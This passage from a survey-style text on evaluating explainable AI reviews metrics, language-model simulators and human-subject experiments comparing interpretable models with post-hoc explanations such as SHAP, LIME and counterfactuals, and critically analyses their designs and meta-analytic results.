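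Sovrano and Vitali used the score to compare two systems with and without their explanations. One system predicts heart disease and explains its predictions with TreeSHAP. The other decides on loan applications and uses a method called CEM to show applicants which factors would change the result. They used two language models in turn to measure relevance when calculating the score.

| System | Language model | Without explainer | With explainer | Gain |
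|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | MiniLM | 0.46 | 1.52 | 1.06 |
| Loans | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Heart disease | MiniLM | 0.53 | 1.49 | 0.96 |
| Heart disease | Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.57 |

The score rose in every comparison, as Sovrano and Vitali had predicted, but the test was easy to pass. Their list of aspects included each factor's contribution to the prediction, which is what the explainers report. Without the explainers, the systems covered fewer than half of the aspects on the list. Sovrano and Vitali themselves call this comparison a naive case. They also report that two studies of how well people answered quizzes about the systems support the score.

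A more serious problem is that the score hardly distinguishes between types of question. With MiniLM, adding TreeSHAP raised the heart system's score for "why" by 1.03 and its score for "where" by 0.91, even though a list of risk factors contains almost no information about where anything happens. The program seems to measure mainly how much relevant text there is. It also doesn't check whether the text is correct, so a system that named the wrong risk factors could score as well as one that named the right ones.

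### Language models as simulated users

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications and sorted their measures into 41 groups, none of which needs human participants. They still call experiments with people the gold standard for testing whether explanations help people.

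Hase and colleagues had already used a language model, T5, as their simulator, and they checked it by doing 600 of its trials themselves. Their judgements of whether an explanation leaked the model's output matched T5's in 78 per cent of trials. The match was weaker on whether explanations helped. An explanation corrected T5's prediction in 159 trials but corrected the human's in only 50 of those, often because the human could already predict the output from the input alone.

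Researchers now use instruction-following language models to make these predictions, without special training for the task. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used GPT-5-mini to predict how three smaller language models would answer questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini was given a passage, a question and the smaller model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to another question about the same passage. It made each prediction with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, across the three models.

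| Explanation of the first answer | Gain |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| A justification the model wrote after it answered | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential text that another language model rewrote | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

A plain statement of which sentence mattered helped a lot, but fluent rewriting did not. The step-by-step reasoning helped most, though much of its content was about the passage rather than the model. When Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini Llama's reasoning, its predictions of Llama improved by 24.0 points. Its predictions of the other two models improved by an average of 18.2 points, about three-quarters as much.

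One of their examples shows how this can happen. The second question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model's reasoning about the first question already includes the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5-mini had predicted a date, but after reading that reasoning, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The reasoning helped GPT-5-mini understand the passage, which would also help it predict any other competent reader.

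Hong and Roth also trained student models, as Pruthi and colleagues did. Step-by-step reasoning was the only explanation type that consistently helped the students. For explanations based on influential words and sentences, the two methods gave different rankings, so a favourable score from a simulator that reads explanations may not hold for one that trains on them. Both methods measure only how useful explanations are for prediction. Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats usefulness, faithfulness and plausibility as separate qualities and argues that no single measure is enough for every task.

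A language model may also ignore the explanation and solve the original problem itself. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues reported evidence of this in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* in September 2026. They asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers on new texts. One classifier, for example, identifies people's occupations from their biographies. The instructions described the task and could include examples of the classifier's predictions, with or without explanations.

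The most telling condition gave the simulators only the task description and the names of the classes. They had no information about the classifier, yet they scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Half the test cases were ones that the classifier had got wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would have scored 0.5. To reach 0.7, it must also have matched at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes:

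$$0.5\times1+0.5\times0.4=0.7$$

The simulator and the classifier may have made mistakes on the same texts. Balancing the cases keeps people from scoring well just by giving the true answers, but a language model that makes the same mistakes as the classifier can still score well without understanding how the classifier works.

Adding examples or explanations changed few of the simulators' predictions. In one comparison, an explanation linked the class "dentist" to words such as "teeth", while another listed only words that counted against it, such as "professor". Both led to the same average score of 0.712. Telling a simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator's own knowledge is less reliable.

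Researchers can try to block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0", so that a simulator has to learn what each label means. Poché and colleagues showed that this rewards explanations that leak the labels' meanings. They created a control explanation that only names the class, for example by linking "Class 0" to the concept "surgeon". The control scored higher than every genuine concept-based method, even though it reveals nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons.

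They recommend including this control, or another that only reveals the labels, whenever a test hides the class names. If a method scores no higher than the control, its score is not evidence that it explains the classifier. When the names are visible, the instructions with only the task and class names can serve as a similar check, because any score people achieve with them is achieved without explanations.

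Poché and colleagues call the shortcut a hypothesis and don't claim that simulators never use explanations. GPT-5-mini clearly used them in Hong and Roth's experiment. The four simulators in the September study had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, did not show the same small gains as the others. A more capable simulator might make more use of explanations, but it would also solve the task better without them.

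### Why a gain cannot rank two models

All the prediction-based scores measure improvement from a starting point, so an explained black box can have a much larger gain than a simple model and still be harder to predict, as in the invented table of four cases.

A simulator's score without explanations depends on how much of the model's behavior it has already seen. In Pruthi and colleagues' question-answering experiment, explanations raised the student's score by 7.9 points when it had 250 examples and by 2.9 points when it had 4,000. With 16,000 examples the gain disappeared, because the student could learn as much from the teacher's answers alone. A tool may therefore look far more valuable when tested on newcomers than on staff who have worked with the model for a year.

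Reporting the accuracies themselves would help only if people predict both models on the same cases. A rule list and a neural network make different mistakes, so experimenters who balance correct and incorrect predictions separately for each model will choose different cases. The neural network might then seem easier to predict only because its cases were easier.

The Degree of Explainability scores each system itself, not the improvement from adding an explanation, so a buyer could use it to compare an explained black box with a simple model. But it adds up relevant statements, and a list of three rules contains very few, so a page of SHAP output would probably score higher even if people could predict the rule list's outputs perfectly.

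## Experiments on how well people understand simple models and explained black boxes

When comparing explained black boxes with simple models, some experimenters test people's understanding with questions that have right answers, while others ask people to rate their own understanding. The two measures often disagree. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 user studies and found that explanations improved rated understanding but had mixed effects on tested understanding.

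### Running a model by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people online to work out the outputs of a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network. The researchers analysed answers from the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried their best. The models had two to five unnamed features and were trained on synthetic data. Participants followed a diagram for the tree and filled in a worksheet for the regression, multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the results. For the network, which had only three nodes in its hidden layer, they did the same for every node.

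The second question changed one input slightly and asked for the new output. Participants could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. A participant who guessed would have a 50 per cent chance of answering each question correctly and a 25 per cent chance of answering both correctly.

| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
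| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

The order matches the usual convention, but the regression's lead over the network on the original input was not statistically significant. Slack and colleagues suspect this is because the two worksheets looked so similar. On the changed input, people did no better with the network than by guessing.

These scores are low for models called interpretable, especially since participants could see the whole model and it had at most five inputs. If everyone who couldn't work out the regression's output guessed, only about 27 per cent worked it out, since 27 plus half of the remaining 73 is roughly 64. The same calculation gives 54 per cent for the tree.

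The worksheet also made the regression harder than it needed to be. After adding up the total $t$, participants had to calculate a probability and answer yes if it was above 0.5. But

$$\frac{1}{1+2.7^{-t}}>0.5\quad\text{exactly when}\quad t>0$$

so they only needed to check whether the total was positive. A worksheet that ended there might have narrowed the gap between the regression and the tree.

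Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each calculation required. In one of their example trees, an input that stops after five questions takes 17 operations, and one that stops after ten takes 32. People made more mistakes on trees as the count rose, but there was no clear trend for the other two models. Nobody did well on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations and sometimes more than half an hour. Only networks required calculations that long, so the experiment can't show whether people struggled because of the length or the type of model.

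This study tested models without explanation tools, and even the network was fully visible. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018, final version 2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, instead varied the number of features and whether people could see a model's calculations. Slack and colleagues report that people simulated the visible models best. According to *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, models with few features were also easier to simulate, but neither visible calculations nor fewer features made people more willing to follow the predictions. Too much visible detail could overload people with information and lead them to follow the model even when it was wrong.

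That may not contradict the case for readable models, because reading a model may help people find some kinds of mistakes but not others. In Lipton's pneumonia example, the fault is in the model, and a doctor reading the coefficients could have noticed that asthma had the wrong sign. Other mistakes arise because a particular case is unusual, and someone busy following the arithmetic may not stop to look at the case. Transparency could therefore help an auditor who has a week to examine a model and hinder a user who has a minute to decide whether to accept one prediction.

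### A points system against explanations of a neural network

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) compared a readable model with post-hoc explanations more directly. In the experiment, 400 adults, representative of the French population in age and gender, imagined that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. One group of 100 got no explanation. Another saw a logistic regression presented as a points system, in which each feature earned points and the total had to pass a threshold. The other two groups learned that a neural network had made the decision. One saw the Shapley importance of each of the six features, and the other saw counterfactuals stating what loan amount or duration would have changed the result.

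Participants first rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 and then answered two test questions on each topic, so the maximum test score is 2.

| Measure | No explanation | Points system | Shapley | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the decision, rated | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Understanding the decision, tested | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Knowing how to reapply, rated | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
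| Knowing how to reapply, tested | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Predicting other cases, rated | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| Predicting other cases, tested | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

The results only partly support John-Mathews's conclusion that post-hoc explanations may resemble a transparent model in people's ratings but are much weaker in tests of behaviour. Counterfactuals matched the points system in ratings of knowing how to reapply, but the points system had the highest ratings on the other two topics. In the tests, Shapley explanations had the highest score for understanding the decision.

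The Shapley group showed the clearest sign of false confidence. They felt significantly better able to reapply successfully than people who got no explanation, yet their test score was almost the same. Similarly, people who got counterfactuals felt more capable of predicting other cases but did significantly worse than people who got no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew attention to the amount and duration of the loan and away from everything else.

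Each explanation helped most with questions that could be answered from it. In the first test, participants had to say whether the instalment rate and years of employment had counted for or against the applicant, which a Shapley explanation shows. In the second, they had to say how to change the loan, and the correct answers were to borrow €3,500 instead of €1,500 and to repay it in 8 months. Few people would guess that asking for more money helps. Someone with the points system could work it out, but a list of importances for the current application doesn't show what another amount would have scored.

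The comparison is also weaker evidence about black boxes than it appears. To keep it fair, John-Mathews chose an applicant for whom the neural network and the logistic regression had the same post-hoc explanation. The Shapley group would therefore have seen the same importances if the bank had used the regression. For this applicant, the large differences in the table come mainly from the information in each explanation, not the type of model behind it. A bank could give applicants both the points and the importances. The results suggest the two would complement each other, but no group saw both.

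Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, by contrast, compared a linear regression and a decision tree with a black box on public policy problems and did not find the interpretable models more explainable. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, take this to show that people can perceive black boxes as just as explainable, possibly because the interpretable models overwhelmed them with information. But they also report that Bell and colleagues measured whether people could anticipate a model's output or pick out its most important feature, which tests understanding rather than perception.

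The second of those tests may put trees at a disadvantage, because people tend to pick the root feature, whereas a bar chart of a black box's feature importances shows the answer directly. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, people only had to follow a path to its end, which a tree diagram makes easy.

### Guessing a bird classifier's answer from its explanation

In the experiment in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, people did best with an interpretable model that includes interactions. The models classified birds by species, using recognisable attributes such as beak shape. Participants first studied four photographs for each of two species, along with explanations. They then saw only the explanations for five new photographs and had to say which species the model had predicted.

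Each explanation listed the seven most important terms. In the model with interactions, about three of the seven were pairs of attributes, so its users saw around ten attributes, while users of the linear model saw seven. The researchers varied the length of the explanations to check whether the extra attributes explained the lead of the model with interactions. Accuracy was highest at seven terms for both that model and the neural network with LIME, so longer LIME explanations would not have closed the gap.

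The way the researchers removed careless participants is a bigger problem. They kept only people who got the first of the five answers right and measured accuracy on the other four. Suppose half of a group understand the explanations well enough to be right 90 per cent of the time, and the other half guess. Their average is 70 per cent. The screening keeps 45 of every 50 people who understand and 25 of every 50 who guess, which raises the average to

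$$\frac{45\times0.9+25\times0.5}{70}\approx0.76$$

In another group, where everyone is right 70 per cent of the time, the average stays at 70. The screening could therefore create a difference of six points between two equally good explanations. The reported scores run from 0.65 for LIME to 0.71 for the model with interactions, so the gaps between them are no larger than that. There is no evidence that the groups differed in this way, but results for all participants would be more convincing.

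Participants also had the explanation of each test case in front of them, so they could do well by reading the answer from it.

### Data scientists reading GAM plots and SHAP charts

Kaur and colleagues tested data scientists with two tools, a GAM with its built-in plots and SHAP applied to boosted trees. Both models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and their accuracy was almost the same, 0.907 for the GAM and 0.904 for the trees.

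In the first study, the researchers planted faults in the data and watched 11 data scientists explore a model with one of the tools. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age, as badly designed software might do when ages are missing. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38. Four of the 11 participants questioned it. One of the others noted that 38 had the strongest influence and said this "makes sense". Another ran a separate check, which agreed with SHAP because it used the same faulty data. Only one participant noticed that three categories of employer, "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt.", were duplicates.

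Participants identified 2.5 of the six issues on average, even though Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any mention of confusion or suspicion. But participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The second study surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Those with the GAM answered more questions about the charts correctly than those with SHAP. They were also more confident and reported less mental effort. Kaur and colleagues wanted to use the same GAM with both tools, but calculating its SHAP values would have taken too much computation. The study therefore compared two combinations of model and explanation tool, and part of the difference in results could come from the models.

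Despite the GAM's advantage, few participants understood the score axis in its plots. When the researchers asked what the axes represented, only 5.6 per cent of all participants accurately described the score axis in explanations of single predictions, and 1.9 per cent did so for the plots of single features. About half did not understand these axes at all, and many mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the true outcomes. These results count against the assumption that a GAM is interpretable because anyone can look at its curves. The curves describe the model exactly, but readers who mistake a feature's contribution for a prediction will misread them.

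For some participants, Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. This did not significantly change how accurately people answered questions such as which feature was third most important. Such questions test whether people can read a chart, which is no harder when the chart is false. People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they had the GAM, but they were about as likely as the others to consider it ready to use. Across all the groups, about two-thirds leaned towards deploying the model.

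### Replacing a readable model with another display

Xuan and colleagues came closer to measuring what a display adds to an already readable model. They showed 200 people in the United Kingdom a model that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. About half saw a decision tree that used three features, and the rest saw a logistic regression that used seven. Nearly 80 per cent of all participants said they knew little or nothing about machine learning.

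Each participant saw four displays in random order, each for a different patient and disease:

- the model itself, as a tree diagram or as an equation with a table of coefficients
- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
- a decision surface, which is a map of how the prediction for one patient changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual for the patient's prediction

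All four were accurate, because the researchers could calculate them from the model. Any misunderstanding therefore came from the reader rather than from an error in the explanation.

For each display, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The display gave enough information to judge the first statement but not the second, which only sounded related. For example, a bar chart can show that glucose is the most important feature, but not whether a higher body mass index raises the predicted risk.

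| Display | Correct on the first statement |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 50% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| Feature importance | 68% |
| Decision surface | 85% |

People did much worse on the second statement. Even with counterfactuals, which did best, only 39 per cent recognised that they could not infer the answer. People who wrongly drew a conclusion were also more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't, and the difference was significant for the bar chart and for the model itself. On the first statement, by contrast, people who were right were more confident than those who were wrong.

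Xuan and colleagues conclude that the displays people understand best are also the most misleading. This holds for the bar chart and the decision surface compared with counterfactuals, but in their regression analysis they find no significant difference on the second statement between either display and the raw model. Replacing the raw model with a decision surface would therefore greatly improve people's answers to the first kind of question without clearly worsening their answers to the second.

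The 35-point gain is not strictly a marginal gain, however, because the displays replaced the model instead of accompanying it, and the questions differed between displays. Reading a prediction off a map is easier than calculating one from seven coefficients, so part of the gain may come from easier questions.

In this study, people's ratings matched their test scores fairly well. They rated the decision surface and the bar chart easiest to understand, and they scored best on the first statement with these displays. But a designer who relied on the ratings would not learn that most readers were drawing unsupported conclusions on the second statement.

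### Kinks in the curves of a GAM

The shape of a GAM's curves also affects how hard they are to read. Where one GAM describes a feature with a smooth line, another trained on the same data can describe it with a jagged series of steps. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked 57 people to rate the mental effort of reading such plots on a scale from 1 to 9. The 144 plots had no labels or context. Another 26 people did not take part because they had failed a short test of reading line graphs.

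The best predictor of effort was the number of kinks, meaning the points where a curve turns from rising to falling or the reverse:

$$\text{effort}=1.724+1.377\,\ln(1+\text{kinks})$$

The predicted effort is 3.9 for a curve with 4 kinks, 4.4 for one with 6 kinks, and 7.1 for one with 50 kinks. Because of the logarithm, each extra kink adds less effort than the one before.

This formula explained 86.4 per cent of the variation between plots in their average ratings, but it was less accurate for individuals' choices. When people chose the harder of two plots, it predicted their choice 75 per cent of the time and the opposite choice 16 per cent of the time. In the remaining pairs, both plots had the same number of kinks. People's average ratings predicted these choices only slightly better, at 80 per cent, so much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from differences between people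 in what they find hard.

Although effort and misunderstanding are different, a preliminary analysis by Kruschel and colleagues found that more people misread values on the plots with higher predicted effort. They suggest that developers could use the formula while training a GAM to look for a version that is easier to read and equally accurate.

That could backfire in a case like the false spike at age 38. The spike adds kinks to the curve, so smoothing it away would make the plot easier for people to read. The plot would still describe the new model correctly, but it would no longer show that something was wrong with the data. Someone auditing the data may be better off with the jagged curve, even though it takes more effort to read.

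### Three displays of the same rules

Rule-based models are supposed to be among the most readable, but a prediction can depend on many rules at once. In *Enhancing the Interpretability of Rule-Based Explanations Through Information Retrieval*, Umbrico, Coraci and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts the risk of arm swelling after radiotherapy for breast cancer. It has 301 rules, which an algorithm extracted from a group of neural networks. The researchers showed 30 people the output for four patients in three forms: the rules that applied to the patient, a radar chart of the contributing factors, and a list that gave each factor a percentage weight.

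Participants rated each form from 1 to 5 for interpretability and usefulness. The raw rules scored significantly lower than the chart and the list on both measures, and the chart and the list did not differ significantly. AI experts and other participants gave similar ratings. The study did not test whether any of the forms helped participants understand the patients' risks better.

A test would have been worthwhile, because the list is easy to misread. For one patient, it gives never having smoked a weight of 77 per cent. A reader might think this raises her risk, since the list doesn't show whether a factor pushes the prediction up or down.

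The weights themselves are also doubtful. Umbrico and colleagues intended to give the highest weights to factors that appear in many of the patient's rules. They borrowed a formula from search engines that favours rare words, and then reversed its scores. Suppose seven equally important rules apply to a patient, and a factor makes up the same share of the conditions in each of the $s$ rules that mention it. Before the reversal, the factor's score is proportional to

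$$s\,\ln\frac{7}{s}$$

This is 1.95 for a factor in one rule, 2.54 for a factor in three and zero for a factor in all seven. After the reversal, the factor in all seven rules correctly gets the highest weight, but the factor in one rule gets a higher weight than the factor in three. People could find such a list clearer than the raw rules and still learn the wrong order of importance from it, so clarity ratings can't show whether they learned the right one.

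### Why the results conflict

Experiments disagree partly because their models differ in size, and researchers mostly test small ones. Slack and colleagues planned to include models with ten features but dropped them after a trial run because people took too long. They also describe six experiments by Lage and colleagues, with a total of 900 participants, in which more complex sets of rules took people longer to use but did not significantly reduce their accuracy. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a similar study of 100 people by Narayanan and colleagues, in which longer explanations and repeated variables slowed people down and left them less satisfied. People with enough time can make up for some complexity by working more slowly, so an experiment that records only accuracy may miss delays that would matter in a busy clinic.

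Presentation can matter as much as the model. Xuan and colleagues mention an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues in which people understood decision tables significantly better than trees or rules, although all three are usually considered readable. Participants in the study by Kaur and colleagues also misjudged how much features contributed because the charts used different scales. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues, 2023) reports similar complaints about scales from 46 people with technical training, who used either LIME or SHAP to interpret a neural network. SHAP's explanations were also significantly harder to understand for cases near the boundary between two classes, so an experiment that happened to use clear-cut cases would give a more favourable result for SHAP.

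What participants already know can help or mislead them. In a trial run, Jalali and colleagues found that people relied on their own ideas about features such as the crime rate instead of reading the explanation, so they renamed the features F1 to F5. Slack and colleagues also used unnamed inputs. Hiding the names gives a cleaner test of whether people can read a display, but it takes away the knowledge that would let a doctor notice a coefficient with the wrong sign. The loan experiment instead used familiar features with surprising effects, so common sense led people away from the right answers.

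Experience with machine learning had more consistent benefits in the survey by Kaur and colleagues. People who had used it for longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. But one participant with four years of experience saw no warning signs in charts that the researchers had deliberately scrambled, while another with two months' experience worried about the spike in the late thirties.

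Whether to measure understanding with ratings or tests remains a large source of conflict, and recent studies still differ. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) had ten novices and ten experts generate and interpret partial dependence plots, feature importances and SHAP values, but it aimed to assess how usable the software was and how satisfied people were with the explanations. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that make recommendations to groups, used both ratings and tests. Participants rated their understanding, answered six test questions and then rated it again, and the analysis used the second rating.

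John-Mathews had people rate themselves before the test so that the questions would not influence their ratings. The ratings therefore capture the confidence that a refused applicant would have on leaving the bank. A test can show people how little they know, so the gap between their confidence and their test scores might have been smaller if they had rated themselves afterwards.

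## Experiments on whether explanations improve decisions

To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers need to compare people who see a prediction and an explanation with people who see only the prediction. People who see both usually decide better than people without any help, but they might have done just as well with the prediction alone.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) criticise an early test of SHAP by Lundberg and colleagues. Five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen from records of past operations. They did better with a system that showed predictions and SHAP explanations than with their own knowledge alone. But they never saw the predictions without the explanations, so nobody can tell whether SHAP contributed anything.

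An AI-only condition splits the improvement into two parts. If $N$ is people's average accuracy with no help, $P$ their accuracy with predictions and $E$ their accuracy with predictions and explanations, then

$$E-N=(P-N)+(E-P)$$

The first bracket is the benefit of the prediction and the second is the marginal gain from the explanation.

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared 300 people who worked unaided, with an AI's predictions, or with both predictions and explanations in the form of Anchor rules. Each person judged 50 cases, either whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. On the income cases, where the AI was right 84 per cent of the time, people with explanations did significantly better than unaided people, but not significantly better than people who saw only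 the predictions. On the reoffending cases, the AI was right 69 per cent of the time and unaided people 64 per cent, and the three groups did not differ significantly. Only 14 of the 200 people who had the AI's help were more accurate than the AI, and ten of those 14 had seen no explanations.

### The average gain across experiments

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis that takes a weighted average of the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In each study, researchers assigned different people to different conditions and asked them for answers that were either right or wrong. Haag left out studies in which people predicted the model's output.

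Because some tasks are harder than others, Haag converted each result to a standardised mean difference (SMD):

$$\text{SMD}=\frac{\text{average with explanations}-\text{average of the comparison group}}{\text{standard deviation of people's scores}}$$

| People with predictions and explanations, compared with | Participants | SMD | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with no help | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
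| People with predictions only | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, the standard deviation of people's accuracy was about 11 percentage points. On that scale, an SMD of 0.52 is nearly six points and an SMD of 0.09 is one point, or one more correct decision in a hundred. The two rows come from partly different studies, so the difference between them is only a rough estimate of what the predictions contributed. Still, most of the improvement over unaided people clearly does not come from the explanations.

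Weak studies may also account for part of the small gain. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as an unclear procedure for assigning people to groups or the removal of participants after assignment.

| Studies included | SMD over predictions only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
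| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |

Excluding the four studies (of 33) with a high risk of bias lowers the estimated average gain only slightly, from 0.09 to 0.07. The gain is then no longer statistically significant, but the interval barely crosses zero. The results are consistent with an average gain of anywhere from nothing to about 0.15, and they make a large average gain very unlikely.

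A gain this small is almost impossible to detect in one experiment. To have an 80 per cent chance of finding an effect of size $d$ at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

people. For $d=0.09$ this is about 1,900 people per group, and Alufaisan and colleagues had 50. Their finding of no clear gain is therefore compatible with Haag's average, and so are many of the other null results in this field.

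An average can hide large benefits from explanations in some tasks and harm in others. Haag estimates that about half the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Most of these differences come from five unusual results. Without them, the average is 0.10 and the share of variation due to real differences falls to 15 per cent.

The type of explanation did not clearly matter. The SMD was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the differences between the three were not significant. The data are too limited to establish Haag's conclusion that the type has no systematic effect. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could be considerably worse than feature attributions or somewhat better.

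Haag suggests that an explanation helps when it suits the task. In one of the experiments Haag included, Chen and colleagues asked people whether making a piece of furniture longer would raise its price. Compared with no help, LIME significantly improved their answers, while SHAP and the curves of a GAM did not. Chen and colleagues thought people had found LIME easier to learn to use. The question also suits LIME, which, unlike SHAP, estimates the effect of a small change in a feature.

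An earlier meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), reached a similar result. People did better with explained predictions than without help, but adding explanations to predictions had no significant effect. The meta-analysis covered only nine articles, which Haag thinks is why a similarly small gain did not reach significance. It also found tentative evidence that people do better with AI help on text than on other data.

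### Doing better than both the person and the AI

A larger meta-analysis is often cited in the same debate, but it measures something else. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. The 370 is not a number of studies, since an experiment with several conditions contributes several effect sizes. They measured synergy, which compares people who have an AI's help with whichever does better alone:

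$$\text{synergy}=\text{person with AI}-\max(\text{person alone},\ \text{AI alone})$$

People working with an AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. This second difference, called synergy, averaged −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07.

Synergy and the marginal gain from an explanation can point in opposite directions. The percentages in this table are invented.

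| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 60 | 80 |
| AI alone | 80 | 75 |
| Person with predictions | 70 | 88 |
| Person with predictions and explanations | 75 | 86 |
| Marginal gain from the explanation | +5 | −2 |
| Synergy with the explanation | −5 | +6 |

In task A, the explanation improves people's decisions, but the AI alone would do better. In task B, people and the AI do better together than either does alone, but the explanation makes their decisions slightly worse. Synergy is the right measure for a bank deciding whether to automate loan decisions, while marginal gain is the right measure for a hospital that must leave the final decision to a doctor.

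Synergy depended mainly on whether people or the AI were better at the task. It averaged 0.46 when people alone outperformed the AI and −0.54 when the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single paper, each with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent accurate with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. In classifying photographs of birds, people were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

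Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference to synergy, and they suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations. This is weaker evidence than Haag's about what explanations add, because it partly compares different experiments, with different tasks and AI systems, while Haag compares groups within the same experiment.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think the pessimism is premature. In the August 2026 version, they re-analysed the same 74 papers and found that the typical experiment gave people a single session of about 30 cases and never told them the right answers, so they had little chance to learn when the AI is reliable. Only ten of the papers included outcome feedback, where participants learned the correct answer after each case.

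| Conditions with explanations | Effect sizes | Synergy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Feedback made no clear difference for people who had no explanations. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to learn how much to trust the AI.

The idea is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The interval for the 24 results with feedback includes zero. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. Alufaisan and colleagues told participants the right answer after every case, and explanations still brought no clear gain. Both figures in the table measure synergy, not the gain from adding explanations for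 people who already have feedback.

Even if feedback does make explanations useful, many professions can't provide it. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Guessing ages with faulty explanations

If explanations work by informing people about the model, bad explanations should help less than good ones. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, tested this with 1,058 people who guessed strangers' ages from photographs of their faces. Most groups saw guesses from the same neural network, and some also saw saliency maps.

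The good maps came from the network itself and mostly highlighted the eyes, the mouth and lines on the skin. A second set came from a different network, which Chu and colleagues trained on photographs with backgrounds altered to reveal the person's age. These maps often highlighted the wall behind the person. A third set was random and highlighted places around the edge of the picture.

| What people saw | Average error in years | 95% interval |
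|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | 9.4 to 10.5 |
| Network's guess | 8.4 | 7.8 to 9.0 |
| Guess and good map | 8.0 | 7.5 to 8.5 |
| Guess and map from the wrong network | 8.5 | 8.0 to 9.1 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 | 8.1 to 9.2 |

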